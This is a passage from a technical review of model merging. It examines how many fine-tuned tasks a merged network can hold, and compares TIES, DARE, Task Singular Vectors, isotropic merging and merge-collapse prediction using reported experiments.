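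Experts from more distant fields did slight harm, even in larger models. At 7 billion weights, adding a mathematics expert lowered the loss on the sciences by 0.014 on average, but it raised the loss by 0.011 at 14 billion and by 0.013 at 32 billion. These effects are small, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if larger models kept tasks further apart.

The paper also finds an elbow in the curve. Five experts gave about 85% of the improvement between one expert and nine, and six gave about 90%. The elbow's position depends on where the experiment stops, so it does not show a capacity of five or six tasks. A pure 1/k curve that stops at nine experts reaches 90% of its total fall at k = 5, and one that stops at a hundred reaches it at about k = 10. The elbow also stayed at five or six experts across model sizes, whereas a limit set by the number of weights should rise with that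 number.

On ordinary benchmarks, merges of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights improved up to about three experts and then levelled off. Wang, Gu and colleagues do not claim that their formula predicts benchmark scores, but the loss still followed it when they extended the pool for the 3-billion-weight Llama to sixteen domains, including Japanese, Korean and medicine. The law is useful for building a general model from related experts, because losses measured with one, two and four experts predict the rest of the curve well, but checking that the merged model keeps each expert's full skill requires testing the tasks one by one.

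### A case in which size did not help

In the GLUE experiments described in the previous section, Cao and colleagues merged the same eight language tasks in three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives the average percentage by which merged models fell below their experts:

| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 13.7% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 13.6% | 17.0% | 19.1% |
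| TIES | 13.3% | 26.1% | 18.6% |
| DARE | 27.1% | 62.6% | 31.9% |
| SLERP | 13.1% | 17.6% | 18.9% |

The smallest model lost the least with every method. This is notable because a better base model should make these percentages smaller even if merging destroys everything the experts learned.

The results suggest that extra weights do not fix a task that merges badly, but they do not establish that size makes merging harder. With plain averaging at 14 billion weights, the losses had a standard deviation of 26 points across tasks. WNLI, which has a tiny test set, accounts for more than half of that model's 19.0% average loss. The average over the other seven tasks would be roughly 10%.

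*CABS+* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Its merged models scored 1.06% below the experts at 7 billion weights, 0.06% below at 13 billion and 1.28% above at 70 billion. The researchers attribute this improvement to the spare weights in larger models. But merging never lowered scores by much at these sizes, so the comparison gives little evidence of where a limit lies.

### Three possible reasons why size helps

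Under the earlier rank estimate, the number of tasks a layer can hold is proportional to its width divided by the rank of each update. ViT-L/14 is 1,024 units wide and the smaller encoders are 768, so its estimated number of tasks is a third higher if the rank stays the same.

*Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) attributes the failure of several merging methods on a compact robot model to a lack of room. It argues that large models can place skills in separate small sets of weights, whereas a compact model has to reuse the same weights. This may be right, but the small CLIP encoder's experts merged badly even though joint training showed that the network had room for all their tasks.

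In the single-question experiments of Rahamim and colleagues, experts survived merging more often when the base model was already close to the right answer. The best evidence at larger scale that a stronger base model helps comes from Yadav and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning more than doubled the eight-expert score at 8 billion weights without adding weights. They suggest that instruction tuning also separates skills inside the network, but they did not test this, and some of the increase must reflect the better starting point. The advantage of ViT-B/16 over ViT-B/32 must also come from something other than the number of weights.

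Larger models may need smaller changes to learn a task. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) reports that experts trained to completion often merged no better than experts trained for a single epoch (one pass through the data). Crisostomi explains this using the case where an epoch is one training step on all of a task's data. The task vector after the first epoch then points exactly in the direction that lowers that task's loss fastest, so adding several such vectors is the same as taking one step of joint training. Further epochs move each expert away from the base model, and the match with joint training gets worse.

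A lower learning rate, which means smaller training steps, does not always produce a better merged model. When Liu, Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the merged model's accuracy rose from 79.2% at the lowest rate to 81.3% at a rate twenty times higher, then fell to 80.7% at the highest. Experts trained at too low a rate may not have learned enough to be worth merging.

Shrinking every update by the same factor also leaves the toy model's limit unchanged. Each task's own effect shrinks along with the disturbance from the others, so their ratio stays the same. Smaller updates can raise the number of tasks only if they use fewer directions or keep the network in the range where the effects of different vectors add.

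Zhu and colleagues partly checked this last possibility by repeating their comparison of task pairs at three model sizes. On instruction prompts, the interaction ratio for code with safety exceeded that for code with mathematics by 5.3 points at 0.5 billion weights, 7.6 at 1.5 billion and 10.6 at 7 billion, so the two pairs did not behave more alike in larger models. But this gap measures the difference between two pairs, not the total interference, and they rescaled the task vectors to a common length separately for each model.

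### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how the largest workable number of merged tasks changes with the number of weights while holding everything else fixed. Yadav and colleagues came closest, but they merged at most eight experts, and their larger models were also better models. Wang, Gu and colleagues covered a wider range of sizes, but they measured an average loss that keeps falling as experts are added, so it can't be used to find a maximum.

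In a suitable experiment, researchers would pretrain networks of several widths on the same data and stop each at the same accuracy on the test tasks, so that none had the advantage of a stronger base. They would then train experts to equal gains over the base, record the length and rank of their updates, and add tasks to the merged model until it retained less than a chosen share of those gains, such as 80%. They would need enough tasks to push even the widest network below that level. They would also need a jointly trained model at each width to show whether the network itself lacked the capacity for all the tasks.

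## Does resolving sign conflicts raise the limit?

A better merging method can help more than a larger model. Many of the proposed methods try to resolve sign conflicts, which occur when one task vector raises a weight and another lowers it. TIES, the best known, keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. It lets image encoders hold a few more tasks, but its results on language models are mixed. A study from October 2026 found that the size of the weight changes predicts which merges collapse, but sign conflict doesn't.

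### How TIES works

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-MERGING*, attribute interference to two causes. Large changes with opposite signs cancel, and small, unimportant changes in one vector dilute important changes to the same weights in another. Their experts performed about as well with only the largest fifth of their changes as with all of them. The method has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest changes, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
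2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total wins, so one large change can outvote several small ones.
3. **Merge.** For each weight, average only the remaining changes that have the winning sign, ignoring zeros.

TIES then multiplies the result by a scaling coefficient and adds it to the base model. The example below has three task vectors with four weights each and keeps the top half of each vector instead of the top fifth.

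| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| Task B | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Task C | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Task A, trimmed | +0.06 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Task B, trimmed | −0.03 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Task C, trimmed | 0 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − | + |
| TIES result | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
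| Plain average | +0.003 | +0.023 | −0.030 | +0.013 |

On weight 1, A's change of +0.06 is larger in magnitude than B's −0.03, so TIES applies A's change in full and discards B's. On weight 3, the two changes have the same sign, so TIES averages them. Plain averaging produces a smaller change on every weight because of cancellation and dilution.

TIES fits task B less well on weight 1, which B changed by −0.03. It leaves that weight 0.09 away from B's value, while the plain average leaves it 0.033 away. The plain average always has the smallest total squared distance from the tasks' changes, so TIES can do better only if large changes matter more than small ones, or if the plain average makes the whole update too weak.

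### How DARE works

DARE, which Le Yu and colleagues published in 2024, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, write each task's contribution as

λ(1 − m)τ/(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of dropping a change, and m is a random list with a 1 for each dropped weight and a 0 for each of the others. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.02 has a one-in-ten chance of becoming 0.2 and otherwise becomes zero, so its average is still 0.02. Two vectors would then overlap on only about 1% of the weights, so few sign conflicts are possible.

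Randomly dropping weight changes and rescaling the rest doesn't necessarily reduce interference. Averaged over the random draws, the merged update equals the plain sum, including its cancellations. A layer's output combines thousands of weights, so much of the randomness averages out, and the merged model should behave roughly like the plain sum with added noise. The noise can be large, since dropping 90% of the changes makes each vector's squared length about ten times as large.

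### How conflict grows with the number of tasks

Suppose that T tasks each push a weight up or down by the same amount, with random signs. The surplus of one sign over the other is then typically about 0.8/√T of the tasks, so the elected sign overrules a share of about

½(1 − 0.8/√T)

This share approaches one half as tasks are added. Trimming slows the rise, because on average only a fifth of the tasks still change any one weight. The table shows the expected share if signs are random and each task keeps a random fifth of its changes.

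| Tasks | Weights with a conflict after trimming | Kept changes overruled after trimming | Changes overruled without trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| 8 | 31% | 21% | 36% |
| 14 | 59% | 27% | 40% |
| 20 | 77% | 31% | 41% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 41% | 46% |

Yadav and colleagues trimmed each expert to its top 20%, then counted sign conflicts among two to eleven experts. Conflicts occurred even between two experts and became more common as the number of experts rose.

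However, assuming random signs overstates the problem in at least one case. Among ten public versions of the language model BERT trained on the same task, the share of weights with a sign conflict reached almost 80% when the researchers trimmed very little. Random signs would give 99.8%. Either the models agreed more than chance would predict, or training left some weights unchanged.

Experts for the same task had sign conflicts about as often as experts for different tasks. Many sign conflicts are therefore weak evidence that two tasks are incompatible. Yadav and colleagues suspect that a large network can learn the same skill through different sets of weight changes.

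### Results on images

In the original paper, TIES beat task arithmetic in every setting where the researchers could tune both methods on validation data. On the usual eight image tasks, TIES scored 73.6% and task arithmetic 70.1% with the small CLIP encoder; with the larger one, they scored 86.0% and 84.5%. On seven language tasks, TIES led by 3.6 points with T5-Large and by 0.7 with the smaller T5-Base. Its accuracy also fell more slowly than task arithmetic's as the number of tasks rose from two to seven.

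Skorobogat and colleagues tested larger merges. With the small encoder, TIES scored 3.9 points higher than the plain sum on 8 tasks, 2.6 higher on 14 and 2.8 higher on 20.

| Tasks | Share of gain retained, plain sum | Share of gain retained, TIES | Total gain in whole tasks, plain sum | Total gain in whole tasks, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51% | 60% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 14 | 24% | 32% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
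| 20 | 12% | 20% | 2.4 | 4.1 |

TIES retains about the same share of accuracy with 20 tasks as the plain sum would with 16, based on linear interpolation between the plain sum's results for 14 and 20. TIES can therefore combine about four more tasks at that level of accuracy. But the total gain still falls as tasks are added, so TIES only slows the decline. With the larger encoder, its lead over the plain sum was 1.6 points on 8 tasks, 0.1 on 14 and 1.6 on 20.

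### How much of the benefit comes from the signs?

Yadav and colleagues removed one part of TIES at a time and measured the drop in validation accuracy. They did this for T5-Base and for eleven tasks trained with (IA)³, a method that learns a small set of numbers that rescale the signals inside a model.

| Removed part | Drop with T5-Base | Drop with (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |
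| Electing a sign | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Ignoring zeros in the average | 1.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Tuning the scaling coefficient | 2.5 points | 5.2 points |

The two parts that mainly control the size of the merged update mattered more than the election.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that the right signs can make a big difference, at least for the small set of numbers that (IA)³ trains. They trained one (IA)³ model jointly on all eleven tasks and used the signs of its changes in place of the elected ones. The merged model's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, above the separate experts' 71.4% and close to the joint model's 73.1%.

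Those signs are hard to find without joint training, which would make the merge unnecessary. With signs estimated from a joint model trained on only 32 examples per task, accuracy reached 67.7% at best. The signs from full joint training also carry information about how to combine the tasks, and the separate experts may not contain that information.

### Results on language models

He et al. compared eight merging methods on versions of Llama and Google's Gemma with 2 to 9 billion weights. Each merge combined five expert models, one each for mathematics, code, safety, following instructions and languages. TIES ranked in the middle group with task arithmetic, and DARE tended to rank lower, particularly on the larger models. TIES and DARE also took the longest to run, because users have to tune both the share of changes to keep and the scaling coefficient.

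Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged up to twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models. With all twelve merged, task arithmetic improved on the base by an average of 1.02 and TIES by 0.13. TIES ran with a coefficient of 0.1 and task arithmetic with 1.0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sign election. The benchmarks tested general ability, so they don't measure how many of the twelve models' own skills survived.

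The *CABS+* experiments of Liu and colleagues include merges that use only trimming, which helps isolate the effect of sign election. RoBERTa is an older and much smaller language model than the other two.

| Merge | Task arithmetic | With trimming only | TIES | Task arithmetic with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2 experts | 41.9 | 44.2 | 44.4 | 42.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 2 experts | 76.0 | 75.8 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
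| RoBERTa, 2 experts | 80.2 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| RoBERTa, 4 experts | 79.6 | 78.5 | 77.4 | 79.8 |
| RoBERTa, 6 experts | 66.6 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 67.2 |

TIES clearly beats task arithmetic only on Qwen, where trimming alone gets nearly the same score. On RoBERTa, TIES trails trimming alone by 0.2, 1.1 and 2.8 points as the number of experts rises. This may be because the sign election overrules more tasks in larger merges, but the tasks also change from row to row and the two methods may have used different settings. These results provide no evidence that electing signs lets a language model hold more tasks. A later section covers experiments in which merged models fall well short of the experts even when overlap or sign conflict is completely removed.

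### Does sign conflict predict collapse?

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, looked for a warning sign that users could compute from the weights before merging. They studied 22 merges of two to eight experts, using Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models. Seven collapsed, meaning they scored more than 10 points below the base model on six general benchmarks or could barely predict ordinary text. The other fifteen scored no more than about a point below the base model, and some scored above it.

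One candidate was the coherence ratio, which extends sign agreement to take account of the relative sizes of the changes. For each weight, it is

(average change)² / average of the squared changes

The ratio is 1 for changes of +10 and +10, and 0 for changes of +10 and −10. If one expert changes a weight by 10 and the other leaves it alone, the ratio is 25/50, or 0.5. The merge that Lee and colleagues studied most closely combined Qwen2.5's mathematics and code models. In that merge, the layer averages of this ratio had a correlation of 0.998 with sign agreement.

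Low coherence was a very poor warning of collapse. A measure's score here is the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen collapsed merge than for a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect warning scores 1. Incoherence (one minus the coherence ratio) scored 0.08, so the merges that collapsed were usually more coherent than the harmless ones. The share of disagreement that comes from opposite signs scored 0.25.

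This is partly because of how the ratio is defined. For K unrelated task vectors of equal length, it is about 1/K, which is the square of the factor 1/√K by which the surplus of signs shrinks. Eight unrelated experts therefore have low coherence even if fine-tuning barely changed any of them. Making every change a hundred times larger also leaves the ratio the same, although it could easily ruin the model.

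### Why size is a better warning

Lee and colleagues' own warning includes size. They define interference I as the variance of the experts' changes to each weight, averaged over the weights. If the disagreements between K experts behave like independent noise, averaging the experts leaves noise of about √(I/K). Multiplying by the coefficient c that they apply to the average gives the interference score:

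c√(I/K)

This scored 0.98. With a threshold of 0.0019, it flagged five of the seven collapsed merges and none of the harmless ones. Replacing the variance with either the average squared change or the square of the average change correctly separated all 22 merges into collapsed and harmless. The second measures only how far the merge moves the weights.

A merge can collapse even when the experts disagree little, as happened in one of the two cases that the score missed. That merge combined Qwen2.5's code model with its instruction-tuned version. The two experts' changes were so similar that their variance was small, yet the average score fell from 68.1% to 39.3%. The researchers merged only the feed-forward layers and kept the base model's attention layers, which pass information between words. A mismatch between the two kinds of layer may have contributed to the drop.

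Lee and colleagues set the threshold using nine merges, then predicted the outcomes of fourteen more and got twelve right. Always predicting "harmless" would have got nine right. Four of the five collapses that the score flagged involve a Qwen2.5 code model, so they are less varied than you might expect from a total of 22 merges.

The best evidence that the size of the weight changes matters comes from a controlled experiment. The researchers trained one copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After each had trained on a billion words and word pieces, merging them did little harm. The merged model scored 55.4%, against 56.1% for the base model. The researchers then trained both experts on about another billion at five times the learning rate. Each got better at its own subject, but the merged model's score fell to 35.8%, even though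 the number of experts and their subjects hadn't changed.

More experts did not make collapse more likely, largely because of the scaling. The method averages K task vectors and then multiplies the average by 1/K, so with eight experts it applies each vector at 1/64 of its full size. The eight-expert merge scored 68.0% and its base model 68.1%, as we would expect if merging hardly changed the base, so this result isn't evidence that one model can hold eight skills.

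### What the repair recovers

PRISM, the researchers' fix, first averages the task vectors. It then sets a threshold for each layer from the measured interference, removes every averaged change below it and shrinks the others by the same amount. A safeguard keeps at least the largest 0.1% of the changes in each matrix. In the merge of the mathematics and code models, this safeguard was triggered in every layer, so the measured interference had little effect on how many changes were kept.

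| Merge of mathematics and code models | Length of update, relative to the plain average | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no merge | 0% | 68.0% |
| Plain average | 100% | 49.5% |
| TIES | 80% | 61.1% |
| DARE, dropping 90% | 285% | 30.0% |
| PRISM | 2.2% | 67.8% |
| Plain average, shrunk to PRISM's length | 2.2% | 68.1% |

About 42% of the signs disagreed in this merge, close to the 50% expected from random signs. TIES recovered much of the loss, but so did lowering c from 0.5 to 0.3, which brought the plain average to 63.4%. DARE made the collapse worse, which is consistent with its longer update. The two task vectors had a cosine of about 0.26. If they were equally long, DARE should make the merged update 2.85 times as long when it drops 90% of the changes, which matches what Lee and colleagues measured.

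PRISM brought all five flagged merges back to within about half a point of the base model. But in the merge above, shrinking the plain average to the same length had the same effect, so the general scores are no evidence that the choice of weights helped.

There is slight evidence that PRISM preserves some coding skill. On one version of the HumanEval programming test, it scored 65.9%, against 62.8% for the base and 62.2% for the shrunken average. It solved five more of the 164 problems than the base. With different prompts, PRISM scored lower than the base, at 51.2% against 56.7%. On competition mathematics, PRISM scored 30.2%, below the base's 38.2% and the mathematics expert's 53.6%. The repair thus prevents most of the damage to the base model's abilities but recovers little of what the experts learned.

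### Do the two kinds of conflict measure the same thing?

As described earlier, Cao and colleagues found no significant link between conflicts in the weights and the loss after merging. The interference score's success is consistent with this finding, because sign disagreement did not predict poor merges in either study. The score works because it also reflects size, which varied enormously in the merges Lee and colleagues tested. Their highest score was more than two thousand times their lowest. Cao and colleagues' experts were all fine-tuned on similar tests of English and probably differed much less.

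The studies also measured different failures. Cao and colleagues measured how far each task fell below its own expert, whereas Lee and colleagues measured whether general ability fell below the base model. A merge that shrinks every task vector almost to zero would be harmless by Lee and colleagues' measure, even though it would lose nearly everything the experts learned. A user can therefore infer from a low interference score that a merge will probably preserve the base model's general ability, but not how many of the experts' tasks the merged model will perform.

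## Can giving each task its own directions raise the limit?

Merging methods that separate tasks by direction raise the limit much further than electing signs does. With twenty image tasks on the small CLIP encoder, TIES, which elects signs, retains about 20% of the experts' gain, while the best direction-based methods retain about 60%. The direction-based methods still retain less of the gain as more tasks are added, and some of them fail on language models.

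### Overlap between directions

TIES and DARE treat each weight separately, so they can't detect conflicts like the one in the earlier four-weight layer, where the two updates changed different weights.

That kind of conflict occurs between the one-pattern pieces that make up the tasks' updates to a layer. Each piece measures how far the layer's input points along its input direction, multiplies that by its strength (the singular value), and adds the result along its output direction. If two tasks have strong pieces with similar input directions, each task's inputs will also trigger the other task's update.

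Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, measured this overlap among eight ViT-B/16 image experts, using each task's 16 strongest input directions in every weight matrix. The overlap is 0 if one task's directions are all at right angles to the other's and 1 if they span the same space. Random directions in a layer 768 units wide would give about 0.02. The average over all pairs of tasks was 0.179, and even the least similar pair scored 0.130. Yet the same task vectors looked almost unrelated when compared as flat lists of numbers, with an average cosine of 0.083.

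If we replace r/n with 0.179 in the earlier estimate (T − 1)r/n, interference becomes as large as a task's own change at about seven tasks instead of 49. This figure is rough because it includes only the 16 strongest directions and treats them as equally strong.

Overlap can also help a task. *No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of each task's update lay within the main output directions of the summed update. This alignment had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of the task's gain retained in the plain sum. The paper found no clear link between the share retained and the cosine between the task's vector and the sum.

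The handwritten digit, house number and traffic sign tasks share many directions, as do the satellite image and aerial scene tasks. These tasks gained most from the merge. The texture, car model and everyday scene tasks share little with the others and gained least. In a plain sum, the directions that several tasks share add up and can outweigh those that only one task uses.

### Task Singular Vectors

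Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, introduced a method that gives every task an equal number of directions and then makes all of them perpendicular. For T tasks, it handles each weight matrix as follows:

1. **Decompose.** Split each task's update into its pieces.
2. **Cut.** Keep the strongest 1/T of each task's pieces.
3. **Collect.** Put all the remaining output directions side by side in a matrix U, and all the input directions in a matrix V.
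4. **Separate.** Replace U and V with the nearest matrices whose columns are all at right angles. If U splits into PDQᵀ, where D holds its singular values, the nearest such matrix is PQᵀ.
5. **Recombine.** Join the new directions using the original strengths, and add the result to the base model.

In the four-weight layer, task A's update has input direction (1, 0) and strength 0.3, and task B's has input direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 0.4. Their output directions are already at right angles. Step 4 turns each input direction by about 18 degrees, to (0.95, −0.32) for A and (0.32, 0.95) for B.

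| Method | A's own change (target 0.30) | Leak from B into A | B's own change (target 0.40) | Leak from A into B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Turn directions to right angles | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Delete the other task's direction | 0.19 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |

Turning the directions roughly halves the leaks and does little harm to either task. It can't remove the leaks entirely because task A's inputs still point along (1, 0), which is not quite perpendicular to B's new direction. The last row shows a stricter approach, discussed below, which stops the leaks but weakens both updates by more than a third.

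Gargiulo and colleagues also proposed a score for the interference between tasks:

‖(UᵀU − I)Σ(VᵀV − I)‖₁

UᵀU contains the cosines between all pairs of output directions, and VᵀV does the same for input directions. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes each direction's cosine with itself, leaving only the overlaps between different directions. Σ contains the strengths, and the outer bars measure the overall size of the result, which is the score. On the small encoder with 20 tasks, the score was highest in the early layers, and the paper's method greatly reduced it for every set of tasks.

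However, the score can miss some interference. For two single-piece updates, it is proportional to the product of two cosines, one between the inputs and one between the outputs. In the four-weight layer, the outputs are at right angles, so the score is zero even though 0.24 leaks into task A.

### What the 1/T rule costs

The rule in step 2 divides a matrix's directions equally among the tasks. If the matrix has 768 directions, each of 8 tasks gets 96, but each of 20 tasks gets only 38. Gargiulo and colleagues also tested this cut without merging the tasks, by adding each task's remaining pieces to the base model separately. The table shows the results for the small encoder.

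| Tasks | Directions per task | Full experts | Experts after the cut | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 92.8% | 92.6% | 85.9% |
| 14 | 54 | 90.9% | 90.3% | 80.1% |
| 20 | 38 | 91.4% | 90.6% | 77.1% |

At 20 tasks, the cut lowers the experts' accuracy by only 0.7 points, while combining them lowers it by another 13.6. The shrinking number of directions per task is therefore not the main reason for the decline up to this size. Even keeping only 3% of the pieces, or about 23 directions, lowered average accuracy by just 1.5 points, and 3% is the share each task would get with 33 tasks. With 100 tasks the rule would leave seven directions each, and with more than 768 it would leave some tasks with none.

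Cutting and separating work much better together than either does alone. For 20 tasks, the plain sum has a normalized accuracy of 66.8%. Cutting alone lowers it to 66.3%, separating alone raises it to 69.9%, and doing both raises it to 84.3%. Without the cut, the 20 tasks would have 15,360 directions in total, but only 768 can be at right angles to each other in this space, so step 4 would have to distort them badly.

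The method also worked best with a scaling coefficient of about 1, so users don't need labelled data to tune it.

### Rank collapse

As tasks accumulate, a few strong directions dominate the sum, which Skorobogat and colleagues call rank collapse. In one 768-wide component of the sixth layer of ViT-B/16, individual experts had a stable rank of about 25. Merging 14 experts, whether by plain sum, TIES or a third method, reduced the stable rank to below 5.

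A sum of experts can have a low stable rank and still contain all of their directions. Suppose that each expert has 25 equally strong directions, that one of them is the same for every task, and that all the others are at right angles to it and to each other. In a sum of 14 experts, the shared direction is 14 times as strong, while the other 336 keep their original strength. The stable rank is then (14² + 336)/14², or about 2.7, although all 337 directions are still there. But any scaling coefficient small enough to control the shared direction may make the others too weak to matter.

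Subspace Boosting, the proposed remedy, decomposes the merged update and raises its weak singular values to a minimum. Suppose the values are 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the threshold is 85% of their total. The first two make up 80%, and adding the third would pass the threshold, so the minimum is the second value, 2. The values become 6, 2, 2 and 2.

With 20 tasks on the small encoder, boosting raised the plain sum's accuracy from 60.3% to 66.4%. The researchers also tried LiNeS, an existing method that shrinks changes in early layers more than in later ones. LiNeS alone gave 63.4%, and the two together gave 77.2%, a gain of 16.9 points that is nearly twice the sum of the separate gains. Boosting may amplify harmful directions in the early layers, where Gargiulo and colleagues found the most interference, and LiNeS would then reduce the harm.

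The advantage of electing signs also disappeared. With boosting and layer-wise scaling, TIES trailed the plain sum by 1.3 points on the 20 tasks.

### Isotropic merging

Marczak and colleagues went further and made the combined update isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. Their simpler method, Iso-C, sums the updates, decomposes the sum and replaces every singular value with the average. The values 6, 2, 1 and 1 would all become 2.5.

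Iso-C doesn't reserve any directions for individual tasks, yet it matches Task Singular Vectors with the small encoder, scoring 86.3% on 8 tasks and 80.3% on 14. This suggests that tasks don't need to be kept fully apart. Much of the loss in a plain sum seems to come from directions having unequal strengths, which a merge can correct while still letting tasks share directions.

This doesn't mean all tasks need the same directions. The directions in the sum come from every task, so many may belong mainly to a single task. Iso-C strengthens these too, as long as they are still clear enough in the sum.

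With more tasks, reserving some directions for each one does help. A second method, Iso-CTS, keeps the strongest directions of the sum as a common set and fills the remaining places with each task's strongest directions outside that set, taking the same number from each task. It then makes all the directions perpendicular and equally strong. On ViT-B/16, Iso-CTS beat Iso-C by only 0.5 points with 8 tasks but by 2.8 with 20. The best split for 20 tasks was 80% common and 20% reserved. In a layer with 768 directions, that leaves each task only about seven of its own, compared with 38 under the 1/T rule.

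On language models, the results depend on the tasks. *GRAM* (Wu and Pan, 2026) merged experts for eight GLUE tasks on Flan-T5-Base, a Google language model. Iso-C scored 77.2%, below plain averaging (78.2%) and Task Singular Vectors (81.7%).

By contrast, *Not All Ranks Are Equal* (Amballa, Saidutta and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for Iso-C than for Task Singular Vectors on six tasks with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. With 16 directions per matrix, normalized accuracy was 81.6% for Iso-C and 76.8% for Task Singular Vectors. All six tasks involve judging how the meaning of one text relates to another, so they probably share more useful directions than the GLUE tasks do.

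### Deleting other tasks' directions

Xia tested the strictest form of separation, Joint Null-Space Projection. This method finds each task's 16 strongest input directions, removes from each task's update everything that lies along the other tasks' directions, and adds the remaining updates together.

On eight image tasks with ViT-B/16, the merged model reached 89.5%, compared with 87.2% for Xia's own version of Task Singular Vectors. The published score for that method is 89.0%, so the advantage may be small. On the small encoder, Xia's method scored 82.9%, below the 85.9% that Gargiulo and colleagues report for theirs. The two groups merged somewhat different sets of weights, so their scores are hard to compare.

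This approach also leaves fewer input directions for each update as the number of tasks grows. With eight tasks, it deletes up to 112 of 768 directions from each update. With 20 it could delete 304, and with 49 it could delete all of them, although reaching that point would take more tasks if their directions overlap. Even with eight tasks, deleting too many directions lowers accuracy, which fell by 2.4 points when Xia doubled the number of directions per task from 16 to 32.

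On eight GLUE tasks with the language model RoBERTa-large, Xia's method scored only 31.4. The plain sum scored 59.7 with a coefficient of 0.2 and 39.8 with a coefficient of 1, which Xia's method uses. The poorly chosen coefficient therefore explains much of the gap between Xia's method and the best plain sum, but not all of it.

Greater overlap can't explain the failure, because overlap was slightly lower for the language tasks (0.142) than for the image experts. A variant that applies the deletion only outside the tasks' common part scored 69.5. This suggests that the language tasks depend on some of the directions they share, although Xia did not test that explanation directly.

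### Leaving places empty

The 1/T rule fills every available place, even if a task doesn't need its full share. Amballa and colleagues instead score each piece by its contribution to its own task minus a penalty for its overlap with other tasks. They pool the pieces from all tasks and layers and keep those with the highest scores. If the penalty for a piece is larger than its contribution, the method leaves its place empty.

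One experiment merged seven rank-16 LoRA adapters for the small CLIP encoder, which together have 112 directions in each matrix. Keeping all of them gave a normalized accuracy of 63.8%. Discarding the 45% without positive scores, which left an average of 61.5 per matrix, raised the accuracy to 66.9%.

The method also chose very different directions from those it would have chosen by keeping the strongest. With a budget of 64 directions per matrix, it kept a task's strongest direction only 13% of the time and its weakest 76% of the time. The strongest directions tend to be shared with other tasks.

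But on these image tasks, the new selection raised Task Singular Vectors' score only slightly, from 66.4% with an equal budget for every layer to 66.9%. On the six language tasks, it raised the method's score from 78.3% to 81.4%. Neither experiment varied the number of tasks, so they don't show whether a better budget slows the decline as tasks are added.

### Several merged models

Another option is to group similar tasks and merge each group into its own model. Wu and Pan group tasks by the angles between their output directions, then merge each group with a version of Task Singular Vectors. On the eight image tasks with the small encoder, two merged models averaged 88.7%, compared with 85.0% for a single model made with Task Singular Vectors. On the larger encoder, the two models scored 94.0%, about the same as a single Iso-CTS merge at 93.9%.

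For images, most of the benefit came from having fewer tasks in each model. When the researchers chose the groups without considering the angles between tasks, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, compared with 3.4 when they merged all the tasks into one model. The choice of groups mattered more on GLUE with Flan-T5-Base, where a single merge scored 81.9%, two random groups 82.4% and two groups based on the angles 83.8%. Increasing the number of groups from two to seven added at most 0.1 points, or 0.6 with a larger version of the model.

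Grouping tasks doesn't increase the number of tasks a single model can hold, because it stores several sets of weights. The system also has to be told, or work out, which task each input belongs to. A later section covers methods that choose the weights separately for each input.

### Does the decline disappear?

The table shows the share of gain retained on the small encoder, with the total gain in whole tasks in brackets.

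| Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 51% (4.0) | 24% (3.4) | 13% (2.5) |
| Subspace Boosting | 82% (6.6) | 57% (8.0) | 30% (6.0) |
| Subspace Boosting with LiNeS | 88% (7.1) | 73% (10.2) | 62% (12.3) |
| Task Singular Vectors | 84% (6.7) | 68% (9.5) | 59% (11.9) |
| Iso-C | 85% (6.8) | 69% (9.6) | 55% (11.0) |
| Iso-CTS | 85% (6.8) | 73% (10.2) | 62% (12.5) |

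These methods delay the decline but don't prevent it. The best three retain a larger share with 20 tasks than the plain sum does with 8, so by that standard they raise the limit by a factor of at least 2.5. Their total gain also keeps rising as tasks are added, while the plain sum's falls. But with Iso-CTS, the twelve experts added in going from 8 to 20 contribute the equivalent of only 5.7 full tasks.

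Part of the drop in the share comes from the choice of tasks, as it did for the plain sum. But the accuracy gap between Iso-CTS and the separate experts also widens, from 6.6 points with 8 tasks to 9.2 with 14 and 13.2 with 20. On the larger encoder, the gap grows more slowly, from 1.1 points to 3.3 and then 4.6.

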